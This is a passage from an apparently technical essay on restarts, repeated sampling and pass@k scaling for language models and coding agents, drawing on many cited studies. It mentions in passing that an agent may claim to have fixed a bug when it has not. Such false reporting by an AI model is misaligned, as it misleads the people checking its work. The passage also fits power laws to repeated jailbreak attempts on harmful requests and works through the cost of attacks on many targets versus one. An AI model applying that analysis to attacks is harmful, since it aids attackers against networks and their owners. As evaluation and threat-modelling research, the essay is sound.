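Restarts cut the clock time for this problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. A circuit-design problem that the original solver could not finish in 24 hours took 165 seconds with restarts. But the time for a block-stacking puzzle, which showed no sign of a heavy tail, fell only from 30 minutes to 23. Gomes and colleagues also tried the 1993 sequence, but it often took too long to reach good cutoffs, so they chose their cutoffs by experiment.

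Restarts suit solvers of this sort especially well, but they help other algorithms too. Wörz and Lorenz proved, under mild technical conditions, that restarts help any algorithm whose run time is long-tailed, meaning that a run that has already lasted a very long time is almost certain to last another hour.

### How language-model agents differ

An agent resembles these solvers in that an early mistake can shape everything that follows. But a Las Vegas algorithm never stops with a wrong answer, while an agent may report that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't, so the theory applies to agents only if a verifier checks the result. Some runs also fail in ways that extra time can't repair. In Ord's half-life model, for instance, the constant rate is the rate at which runs fail, not the rate at which they finish, and a failed run never succeeds. The cutoff formula still works for such an agent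 if F(t) counts only verified successes.

Restarting an agent adds cost because the new run has to read the same files again. But in a long run, each call costs more than the one before, because the model rereads the whole history every time. If every call adds one unit of text, a run of 30 calls processes 465 units, while two runs of 15 calls process 240. The difference in price is smaller when the provider discounts text it has stored.

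Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested fixed cutoffs on real bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash seven bugs each, with five runs per bug and up to 30 model calls per run. An external program ran hidden tests after every action and recorded the first call at which the fix worked. The researchers could calculate from these records how any cutoff would have performed with the same total of 30 calls.

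Stopping Luna after 16 calls and giving the other 14 to a fresh run raised its success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The whole gain came from one failed run on one bug. The same cutoff lowered DeepSeek's rate from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successes came after call 16. The tested versions of the 1993 sequence did worse still, with success rates between 46% and 67% for Luna and zero for DeepSeek, since none included a run long enough for DeepSeek to finish. The theorem assumes unlimited time, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that it is a poor guide to a budget of 30 calls.

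Luna's small gain did not appear on new bugs either. It solved seven new bugs in every run by call 15, so a cutoff at call 16 made no difference. On five harder ones, it succeeded once in 25 runs, at call 23, which the cutoff would have prevented. Over all 19 bugs, the success rates were 68.4% without the cutoff and 68.2% with it. These are few tasks from a single library, so the cutoff could still help or hurt modestly elsewhere.

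Longer runs did not show the late successes that a heavy tail would produce. Jain and Vedam gave Luna 20 runs of up to 60 calls on four bugs that it had failed to fix in 30. Only one run succeeded, at call 17. Seventeen runs ended after Luna sent three unusable commands in a row. Restarting after such a breakdown raised the estimated success rate from 5% to 9%, and a cutoff at 30 calls did no better. This suggests that most of the agent's failed runs would never have succeeded, even with more calls.

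### Whether anyone can tell that a run is lost

A fixed cutoff depends only on elapsed time. Someone who could tell that a run had gone wrong would do better, but only if a new run had a good chance of succeeding. Jain and Vedam calculate this effect exactly. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and an alarm flags 90% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. If a fresh run succeeds with probability p in the remaining budget, restarting on every alarm changes the success rate by 0.5p − 0.05. The same alarm therefore raises the success rate by 35 percentage points at p = 0.8 and lowers it by 5 at p = 0.

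*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures where failed runs go wrong. The researchers had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 software bugs eight times each. It fixed 77 of them every time and never fixed 28, which limits how much restarts can matter. The researchers then took 47 failed runs on bugs the model had fixed two to six times, rebuilt the agent's working environment at many points in each run, and let the agent continue from each point repeatedly. They used the share of continuations that succeeded to estimate the chance of success at each point.

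The largest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first code edit, often when the agent settled on a wrong diagnosis. This resembles the bad early choices in the older solvers, although in 30 of the runs the chance fell over several steps rather than mostly at one.

Restarting each failed run at the point where a new one had clearly better prospects would raise expected success on these bugs from 44% to 57%. In a test of 240 such restarts, 39% succeeded, against an estimated 26% for carrying on. However, finding those points took an average of 331 continuations per run, so the method is not a practical way to save money. Cheaper methods lowered the expected success rate. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 7 points, and restarting where an AI model judging the transcript marked the first mistake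 lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The two newest judge models also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

A system that kept some of the failed run's work did better. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from the visible part of a run. The share of bugs Qwen3.6-27B fixed rose from 66.6% to 71.8% when restarts could reuse earlier edits, but only to 66.8% when restarts were completely fresh. Reusing edits breaks the assumption that runs are independent, so the classical theory doesn't cover most of this gain. The method seems closer to continuing a single run than to repeated sampling.

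### Splitting one budget into several runs

Another option is to decide in advance to divide a budget between several shorter runs. Let s be the chance that one undivided run succeeds, and suppose that it is r times the chance for a run half as long. Two half-length runs then beat the long one when

s < r(2 − r)

If doubling a run's length multiplies its chance of success by 1.4, splitting a long run into two half-length runs helps whenever the long run would succeed less than about 84% of the time. If doubling multiplies the chance by 1.9, splitting helps only below 19%. If doubling the length more than doubles the chance, splitting never helps. This was the case for DeepSeek on the SymPy bugs. It may also be the case for an agent attacking a network, if longer token budgets let it finish chains of steps that it can't finish in short runs.

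In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for success rates that rise more and more slowly as the budget grows, and tested splitting the budget on three search games. In the first, a model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve that has a single narrow peak and several lower decoys. In the second, it looks for rewards in a branching tree where some branches start well and then stall. In the third, it chooses settings for 15 switches, four of which control most of the score. Each model had 48 queries, either in one run or divided among two, three or four runs, and kept the best result.

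Splitting usually helped. With four runs, GPT-5's average score on the tree rose from 0.63 to 0.94 of the maximum, and GPT-5-mini's score on the curve rose from 0.77 to 0.91. One exception was GPT-5 on the switches, where four runs lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.76.

A single run could have made all the same queries, and JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that splitting can never beat the best possible single run on these games. Splitting still helped because the models fell far short of that best run. They tended to settle near an early good result and keep searching there, and a new run forced them to look elsewhere. The models date from 2025, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so newer systems may gain less. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones and also found smaller gains from splitting for newer models.

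Restarts corrected one bad habit but did not give the models a good search method. Even after splitting, the models mostly scored below search programs a few lines long, which reached 0.97 on the curve, 0.96 on the tree and 0.84 on the switches.

### What restarts cannot add

The 1993 guarantee compares a restart strategy only with the best one for the same searcher, so it doesn't show how a weak model compares with a strong one. Suppose a weak model's best option is a 10-hour run that succeeds 0.1% of the time, and a strong model's is a 10-hour run that succeeds 30% of the time. With ideal restarts, the weak model still needs about 10,000 hours per success and the strong model about 33. A better cutoff could narrow the gap between two models only if the weak one had been wasting a larger share of its time on hopeless runs.

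There is some evidence that weaker agents gain less from restarting. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, which fixed 34% of bugs per run, compared with 68% for the larger model. Restarting at the measured points raised the smaller model's expected success by 5 percentage points and the larger model's by 13. Their explanation is that a fresh start helps little when an agent rarely succeeds within a few steps. The smaller model also ran out of steps much more often, which makes its restart results less reliable.

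Restarts can still change what a test appears to show. Anyone who ran the original solver on the circuit-design problem for a day would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem, yet the same solver with random choices and restarts needed less than three minutes. The original solver would eventually have succeeded, because it tries every combination. There is no such guarantee for a language model, so evaluators have to measure its success rate at short cutoffs.

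## Many tasks and many targets

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. At p = 0.1, a hundred attempts all fail only about once in 38,000 times. Coverage of a set of tasks improves much more slowly. Brown and colleagues fitted their coverage curves with power laws, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides what remains unsolved by the same factor. The fits were rough, most obviously on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proof problems. Other researchers found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to get AI models to comply with harmful requests.

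Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how failure could fall exponentially with more attempts on every task but only as a power law on average. They attribute this to a small share of tasks with such low success rates that they stay unsolved long after the rest are solved.

### Where the power law comes from

Let f(p) be the density of success rates across the tasks, so that f is high near zero if many tasks are very hard. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts at each is

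U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only tasks with very small p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)^k is almost exactly e^(−kp). Now suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(a−1) near zero, where C and a are positive constants. Substituting z = kp gives

U(k) ≈ C·k^(−a) ∫ z^(a−1) e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(a)·k^(−a)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and its value, Γ(a), doesn't depend on k. The unsolved share therefore falls like k^(−a).

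A simpler argument gives the same result. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the tasks with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which is proportional to (1/k)^a for this density.

A smaller a means that more tasks have success rates near zero. Cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is 100 times at a = 0.5 and 10,000 times at a = 0.25.

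Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a true power law in coverage implies a density of this form. Other densities give other curves. If every task has the same p, failure falls exponentially with k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the density drops towards zero fast enough as p gets small, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k. Something like this happened with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Every harmful request in the test got past its safeguards within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average improvement.

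*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the unsolved share when success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The table compares tasks whose success rates follow Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has an average p of 0.1 and a = 0.5, with tasks that all have p = 0.1.

| Attempts per task | Unsolved if every task has p = 0.1 | Unsolved under Beta(0.5, 4.5) |
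|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 20% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 2.1% |

The two sets have the same expected success rate when each task gets one attempt. Bay and Yearick prove that, for any k above one, a set of tasks that vary in difficulty has lower coverage than a set of equally hard tasks with the same average p.

### Measured exponents

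Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the exponent a for seven Pythia models, an old family of open models, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The exponent rose steadily with size, from 0.194 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 0.370 for the largest (12 billion), so the weaker models had the heavier tails. For six company models and 159 harmful requests, it ranged from 0.256 to 0.492. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) added two measurements, one on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and one on SWE-bench Lite, which uses real software bugs. The last column of the table is 10^(1/a).

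| Tasks | Model | a | Extra attempts to cut the unsolved share tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Pythia 70M | 0.194 | 140,000 times |
| Competition mathematics | Pythia 12B | 0.370 | 500 times |
| Harmful requests | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 8,000 times |
| Harmful requests | GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 110 times |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 870 times |
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 agent | 0.12 | 200 million times |

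The largest multipliers are only illustrations, because they go far beyond the data. The SWE-bench figure comes from 250 attempts per bug, and the mathematics figures from 10,000 per problem.

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, also derived a power law, but from different assumptions. He assumed that a model has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, and that the chance of failure varies across questions according to a Beta distribution. Fitting the resulting power law to Brown and colleagues' mathematics and programming curves gave an exponent of about 0.35.

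Levi also found that those curves can be fitted well by assuming that all questions are equally hard but the attempts at each one overlap more and more, so that each new attempt adds less than the one before. The shape of the average curve can't separate this explanation from differences in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each problem separately and saw exponential declines, but their estimator uses only the number of successes on each problem, so it would give nearly the same curve even if the attempts were related. Bay and Yearick provide better evidence for differences in difficulty. They measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem in published data and found it close to zero.

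The exponents are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large term that falls quickly can hide a small one that falls slowly, and a fit to few attempts then gives the wrong exponent.

Small benchmarks also limit the range of k over which a power law can hold. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reanalysed 127 school-level mathematics problems for which Brown and colleagues had published 10,000 attempts each. The model solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time. After a few dozen attempts, almost all the remaining failures came from that one problem, and the chance that all k attempts at it fail falls exponentially with k. The same must eventually happen with any finite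 set of tasks, once only the hardest solvable one is left, so a measured power law can't continue forever.

### Two different heavy tails

Restarts are useful when run times on a single task have a heavy tail, but the heavy tail behind the power law comes from differences between tasks. Every attempt here is already a fresh start, so a task with p = 0.0001 has the same p on the next attempt, and the only way to get better odds is to switch to another task.

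Meir and colleagues built a method on this idea. They compared how many different tasks a model can solve under two ways of allocating a fixed total number of attempts. The first is to work on each task until it is solved before starting the next. The second, which they call Reset-and-Discard, is to make one attempt at a task, then remove the task from the queue if the attempt succeeds or move it to the back if the attempt fails.

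A task with success probability p takes 1/p attempts to solve on average. If a is below 1, as is every exponent in the table above, the average of 1/p over all tasks is infinite, because very hard tasks are common enough to outweigh all the others. If a model works on each task until it solves it, the number of tasks solved then grows only like t^a, where t is the total number of attempts. At a = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts solves only ten times as many tasks.

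Now suppose there is an endless supply of tasks and the model moves on after every failure. Each attempt is then at a new task drawn at random, so it succeeds with probability equal to the average of p. The expected number of attempts per success is

1 / (average of p)

which is finite for any set of tasks that aren't all impossible, so the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. (This is the restart formula with a cutoff of one attempt.) For example, if half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001, working each one to completion takes 501 attempts per success, but moving on takes 4.

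Meir and colleagues proved that switching tasks after every attempt beats staying on each task for longer, whatever the distribution of difficulty. A failure is evidence that a task is hard, so another attempt at it is less likely to succeed than a first attempt at a new task. If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, a task that has failed n times will succeed on the next attempt with probability 0.5/(5 + n). That is 10% for a new task, 5% after five failures and 1% after 45.

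They tested the two policies on HumanEval with three models. They recorded up to 100 attempts at each problem, then shuffled the records many times to simulate how each policy would have used the same budget. The table gives the share of problems solved by Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three.

| Total attempts | Each problem until solved | Moving on after every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 9.3% | 63.7% |
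| 492 | 24.5% | 84.7% |
| 820 | 39.8% | 88.4% |

The advantage was greatest at the start. The first 164 attempts solved one problem every 1.6 attempts, but between attempts 492 and 820, each further problem took about 54 attempts because only hard ones were left. Given enough attempts, both policies reach the same coverage.

The savings were larger for the coding agent on SWE-bench Lite. To fix 10% of the bugs, the agent needed 6,448 attempts when it worked on each bug until that bug was fixed, and 182 when it moved on. To fix 25%, it needed 16,165 attempts the first way and 922 the second.

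Moving on also helped when the verifier was imperfect, though less. In a HumanEval simulation where the verifier accepted 8% of wrong answers and rejected 8% of right ones, moving on reached 58.9% after 164 attempts, compared with 25.5% for the stubborn policy. The gap had almost disappeared by 820 attempts. Wrongly accepted answers helped the stubborn policy because they ended its attempts on hard problems sooner.

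### One chosen target or any target

Meir and colleagues had workloads such as programming and mathematics in mind, so applying their result to attacks is an inference. But the arithmetic is the same if each task is a target, such as a company's network, and p is the chance that one attempt breaks into it. Unlike a spy who needs files from one particular ministry, a ransomware gang can often switch to an easier target, since many companies would pay.

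Suppose success rates across targets follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution. The gang, which moves on to a new target after each failure, needs an average of 10 attempts per success. If the spy's target is in effect drawn at random from the same distribution, the spy's expected number of attempts is infinite.

The spy could still get in, even though the average number of attempts needed is infinite. Thirteen attempts give slightly better than even odds, about 420 give a 90% chance, and about 43,000 give 99%. The average is infinite because a small share of targets would take an enormous number of attempts, and the spy may have been assigned one of them. In reality, an important target is probably better defended than a random one, which would lower the spy's chances.

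The distinction also affects how well a weak model can substitute for a strong one. Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted curves for the smallest and largest Pythia models show the size of this effect, with mathematics problems standing in for targets. The first row of the table gives the expected number of attempts per success for someone who will accept a solution to any problem. The other rows give the number of attempts needed for a given chance of solving one randomly chosen problem.

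| Goal | Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 3,100 | 61 | 50 |
| One random problem, 25% chance | 8,500 | 19 | 450 |
| One random problem, 50% chance | 300,000 | 120 | 2,500 |
| One random problem, 90% chance | 5 billion | 20,000 | 250,000 |

Someone who will accept a solution to any of the problems can replace the larger model with the smaller one if attempts are 50 times cheaper, but for a 90% chance of solving a given problem, they would need to be 250,000 times cheaper. Only the 25% row lies within the 10,000 attempts measured for both models, so the last two ratios are extrapolations. They may also be specific to these models. Brown and colleagues observed that coverage curves within a model family tend to have the same shape and differ mainly by a shift along a logarithmic scale of attempts. If that held exactly, the ratio would be the same at every level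 of coverage.

If the inference is right, a weak model is most useful to attackers who don't care whom they hit. The average success rate over many targets measures this risk almost directly, even with one attempt per target, but it is a poor measure of the risk to a single well-defended target.

### When the easy targets run out

The figure of 10 attempts per success assumes that new targets never run out. With a fixed list, the attacker uses up the easy ones first. The next table shows the results, under the same Beta distribution, for an attacker who starts with 1,000 targets and attempts every remaining one once per round.

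| Rounds completed | Targets broken | Total attempts | Attempts per success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 13 | 503 | 8,900 | 36 |
| 100 | 798 | 34,000 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 935 | 123,000 | 2,010 |

The first hundred successes take 10 attempts each, but after a thousand rounds the attacker needs more than 2,000 attempts for each further success. A fixed list of targets limits an attacker less when the list is longer. A gang that can choose among a million companies and has the money for 50,000 attempts will run out of money before it has tried every company once.

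Defenders can shorten the list too, and they will tend to find the easy weaknesses first, since they can run the same models on their own systems. If they fix every target on which an attempt has more than a 1% chance of success, 23% of the targets remain and the attacker needs about 300 attempts per success instead of 10. Fixing only the 23% that are hardest to attack would barely affect an attacker who accepts any target, because those targets add so little to the average success rate.

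Some targets may have a success rate of exactly zero. Bay and Yearick show that coverage then levels off at the share of tasks with a non-zero rate, and Levi's formula includes a ceiling for the same reason. If half of all targets are impossible and the rest follow Beta(0.5, 4.5), an attacker who accepts any target needs an average of 20 attempts per success, twice as many as if none were impossible. If the attacker needs one particular target, there is a 50% chance that no number of attempts will succeed.

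It is hard to know how common such targets are, because no number of failures proves that p is zero. In the data that Singh and Singh reanalysed, Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 competitive programming problems, but it may still be able to solve some of them with more attempts.

Switching between targets may also take extra effort. Meir and colleagues' proof that one attempt at a time is best assumes that every attempt takes the same effort, but an attacker has to map a new network before attacking it. If mapping takes as much effort as ten attempts and the attacker never returns to an abandoned target, the best plan under Beta(0.5, 4.5) is to give each target about 15 tries. A success then takes the effort of about 38 attempts on average instead of 10, but the average would be infinite if the attacker stayed on one target until it succeeded.

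Finally, real targets may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes partly from how researchers build benchmarks, choosing problems with a spread of difficulty so that few are trivial or impossible. They add that researchers are more likely to pay attention to data with a neat pattern. If any target will do, the cost of an attack depends only on the average success rate, whether or not targets follow a power law. The infinite expected cost of attacking a single random target does depend on how many targets are very hard, and a benchmark can't show how many there are among networks or software in use.

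## Experiments in mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming problems often come with answers or tests, so researchers can compare a weak model that gets thousands of attempts with a strong model that gets one. Brown and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2024, with models that are now old. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B made 10,000 attempts at each problem in sets of school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs and competitive programming. An agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts at each software bug in SWE-bench Lite.

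The agent fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. The best system of the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% in a single attempt. On all five sets, the weaker models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than GPT-4o did in one. Even the tiny Pythia 160M, which solved 0.27% of the MATH problems per attempt, solved 57% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

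Brown and colleagues also compared prices, using the same agent software with three models.

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek fixed more bugs than the stronger models for less than a third of the price, but the comparison favours DeepSeek because it got five attempts at each bug and the stronger models got one. A bug also counted as fixed if any of DeepSeek's five patches passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests and would have to choose among the patches some other way.

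For the same amount of computation, Llama 3 8B had higher coverage than the 70B model on word problems, competition mathematics and proofs, but the 70B model was almost always the better choice for competitive programming.

### Choosing among the answers

Outside a benchmark, a word problem has no answer key, so Brown and colleagues tested common ways of picking one answer from many: taking the most frequent answer, taking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama 3 8B's coverage on MATH, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

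The correct answers that these methods missed were probably not just lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to word problems, including some to problems it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. A good enough judge could have used that reasoning to help identify the correct answers.

As with MAKER's votes, extra attempts help the vote only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If 20% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, the vote eventually settles on the wrong answer even though coverage approaches 100%. In data that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama 3.2 1B made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%, and its accuracy barely improved after about 64 attempts.

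Scoring models have a related weakness. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that picking the highest-scoring answer can give worse results as attempts increase, because each additional wrong answer is another that an imperfect scorer might rate highest. Their method discards rare answers, then picks the highest-scoring of the rest. They also proved that no method has a better worst-case guarantee, apart from constant factors.

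Even that guarantee is weak when correct answers are rare. If the method returns one answer, the main term in its worst-case loss is proportional to ε/√p, where ε is the scorer's typical error and p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.005, ε has to shrink to a tenth of its size to keep the same guarantee. A weak model that relies on rare successes therefore needs a more accurate scorer than a strong model does.

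### Tests that accept wrong programs

Running a program against tests is usually a better check than voting, but the tests may be incomplete. Stroebl and colleagues measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks that each have an original version and a version with many more tests. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to decide which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

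Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o at any budget because extra attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be right. If an attempt is correct with probability p and wrong but passing with probability f, the first program to pass is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

For a weaker model to match a stronger one that is right 90% of the time in one attempt, its rate of false passes per attempt (f) can be at most one ninth of its rate of correct solutions (p). That allows one false pass in 18 attempts when p = 0.5, but only one in 900 when p = 0.01. The weaker models' extra false passes came mostly from tasks with especially poor tests.

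Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best number of attempts if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. It was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts cost nothing, because the first few attempts solve the easy tasks and false passes are more likely on the hard ones that remain. For some other models, the false-pass rate rose more slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile.

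This limit depends on the tests as well as the model, and better tests would raise it. Tests that reject correct programs are less of a problem, because they usually only increase the number of attempts needed. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 35 of 122 competitive programming problems.

### Eight attempts with a small model

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a system could pick out correct patches without seeing the benchmark's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, one run of the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0%. Eight runs produced at least one correct patch for 79.0% of tasks, and automatic selection chose a correct patch for 76.4%. Selection captured 78% of the improvement possible from eight runs.

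The selection had two stages. AI judges first voted on each patch separately, and the system dropped any patch that got no votes. GPT-5.4 nano then compared the remaining patches in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a patch won only if it was preferred both times. The system submitted the patch with the most wins.

The researchers also compared four models using only the pairwise stage. The single-run rate in the next table is an average over the eight runs, so the figure for GPT-5.4 nano differs slightly from the 67.0% above.

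| Model | One run | Chosen from eight runs | At least one correct in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% |

The single-run rates differ by almost 15 percentage points, but after eight runs coverage differs by less than 5. With a perfect verifier, eight runs of any of the three weaker models would beat one run of GPT-5.4 nano, but with automatic selection, only eight runs of Qwen3.6-27B do.

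Asking a judge the same question repeatedly helps only up to a point. If a judge picks the correct patch with probability 1/2 + σ, a majority of r independent verdicts is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). In one test with Qwen3.6-27B's patches, σ was 0.04, and it rose to 0.09 when the judge had access to the rest of the code. Even at 0.09, this formula requires 185 verdicts to guarantee an error rate below 5%. The measured σ is also an average, and if a judge consistently picks the wrong patch in a particular pair, more votes won't correct the error. For GPT-5.4 nano, going from one vote per pair to three raised the share of tasks solved only from 75.5% to 76.2%.

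The small model was not clearly cheaper than Claude Opus 4.5. Generating and judging its patches cost $1.10 per task with three votes per pair. The researchers quote a published result in which Opus 4.5 solved 76.4% of tasks at $1.05 per task. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

### Blind spots

On 89% of the tasks that the full system missed, none of the eight patches was correct, so better selection could not have fixed those failures. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a task a "blind spot" when a model has no chance of producing a correct result. Only a different model, or a change such as a new hint, can help with such tasks.

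Going from eight to sixteen attempts raised GPT-5.4 nano's coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, which is one more task. The researchers point out that such a plateau doesn't show how many of the unsolved tasks are blind spots. The model made eight more attempts at each of the 105 tasks left unsolved after the first eight, or 840 attempts in total, and solved one task. If it had a 1% chance per attempt on all those tasks, it should have solved about eight. But a chance of one in a thousand would fit the result well, and about 3,000 attempts per task would then solve nearly all of them.

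### Correlated attempts

Two attempts at the same problem are more likely to have the same outcome than attempts at two different problems, because some problems are harder than others. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem, Bay and Yearick define the effective number of attempts as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number actually made. This can never exceed 1/ρ. For example, tasks whose success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution have ρ = 1/6. A hundred attempts at each task are then worth 5.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 6.0. In four of Brown and colleagues' experiments, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth only about two.

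The formula describes how precisely repeated attempts measure a model's average score. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should add problems rather than attempts, but each extra attempt still improves the chance of finding a solution, even after the first handful. In the Beta example, where the average p is 0.1, a thousand attempts at each task leave only 6.5% of the tasks unsolved. Six attempts per task would leave 53% unsolved if every task had p = 0.1.

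Apart from these differences in difficulty, attempts at the same problem are close to independent. Correlation is a bigger problem when several judges vote on an answer. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Many reasoning models owe part of their skill to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. A model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this lets a model solve new problems or only raises p on problems it could already solve occasionally. They tested models on mathematics, programming and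 visual problems before and after such training. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The trained models did better than their earlier versions with one attempt, but the earlier versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the earlier version of a model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

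An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 30% to 90% but lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. The average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the model almost always solves both before training and solves only the first afterward.

Other evidence supports this reading. Yue and colleagues found that the earlier model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so training had probably not produced a new kind of solution. To check for lucky guesses, they looked at 25 word problems that the earlier model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. It reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. Making the trained model's output more random, to restore some variety, did not close the gap between the two models.

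Later papers dispute the extent of this catch-up. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) accepts that base models catch up on final answers, but argues that the training rewards correct reasoning. If so, counting final answers could understate what the training adds. The hand checks suggest that guessing explains little of the catch-up, though they cover only a few dozen problems.

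Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify a reason why ordinary training may not reach new problems. A common method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem by computing

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation

with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, the result is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts at a problem where p = 0.001, this happens 99.2% of the time.

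To get around this, Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on those solutions, then used ordinary reinforcement learning, and did all of this three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The new versions solved 226 of the 538 cases in which the original models had failed all 256 attempts, but failed in 38 cases that the originals had solved.

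This shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can let a model solve additional problems within 256 attempts, but the new solutions may come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises coverage at every number of attempts. The main comparison by Cai and colleagues doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate the teacher's effect from that of reinforcement learning. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what models could solve. In their own tests, the results of ordinary training varied widely, raising one model's pass@256 on a competition from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowering another's on a different benchmark from 73.6% to 55.4%.

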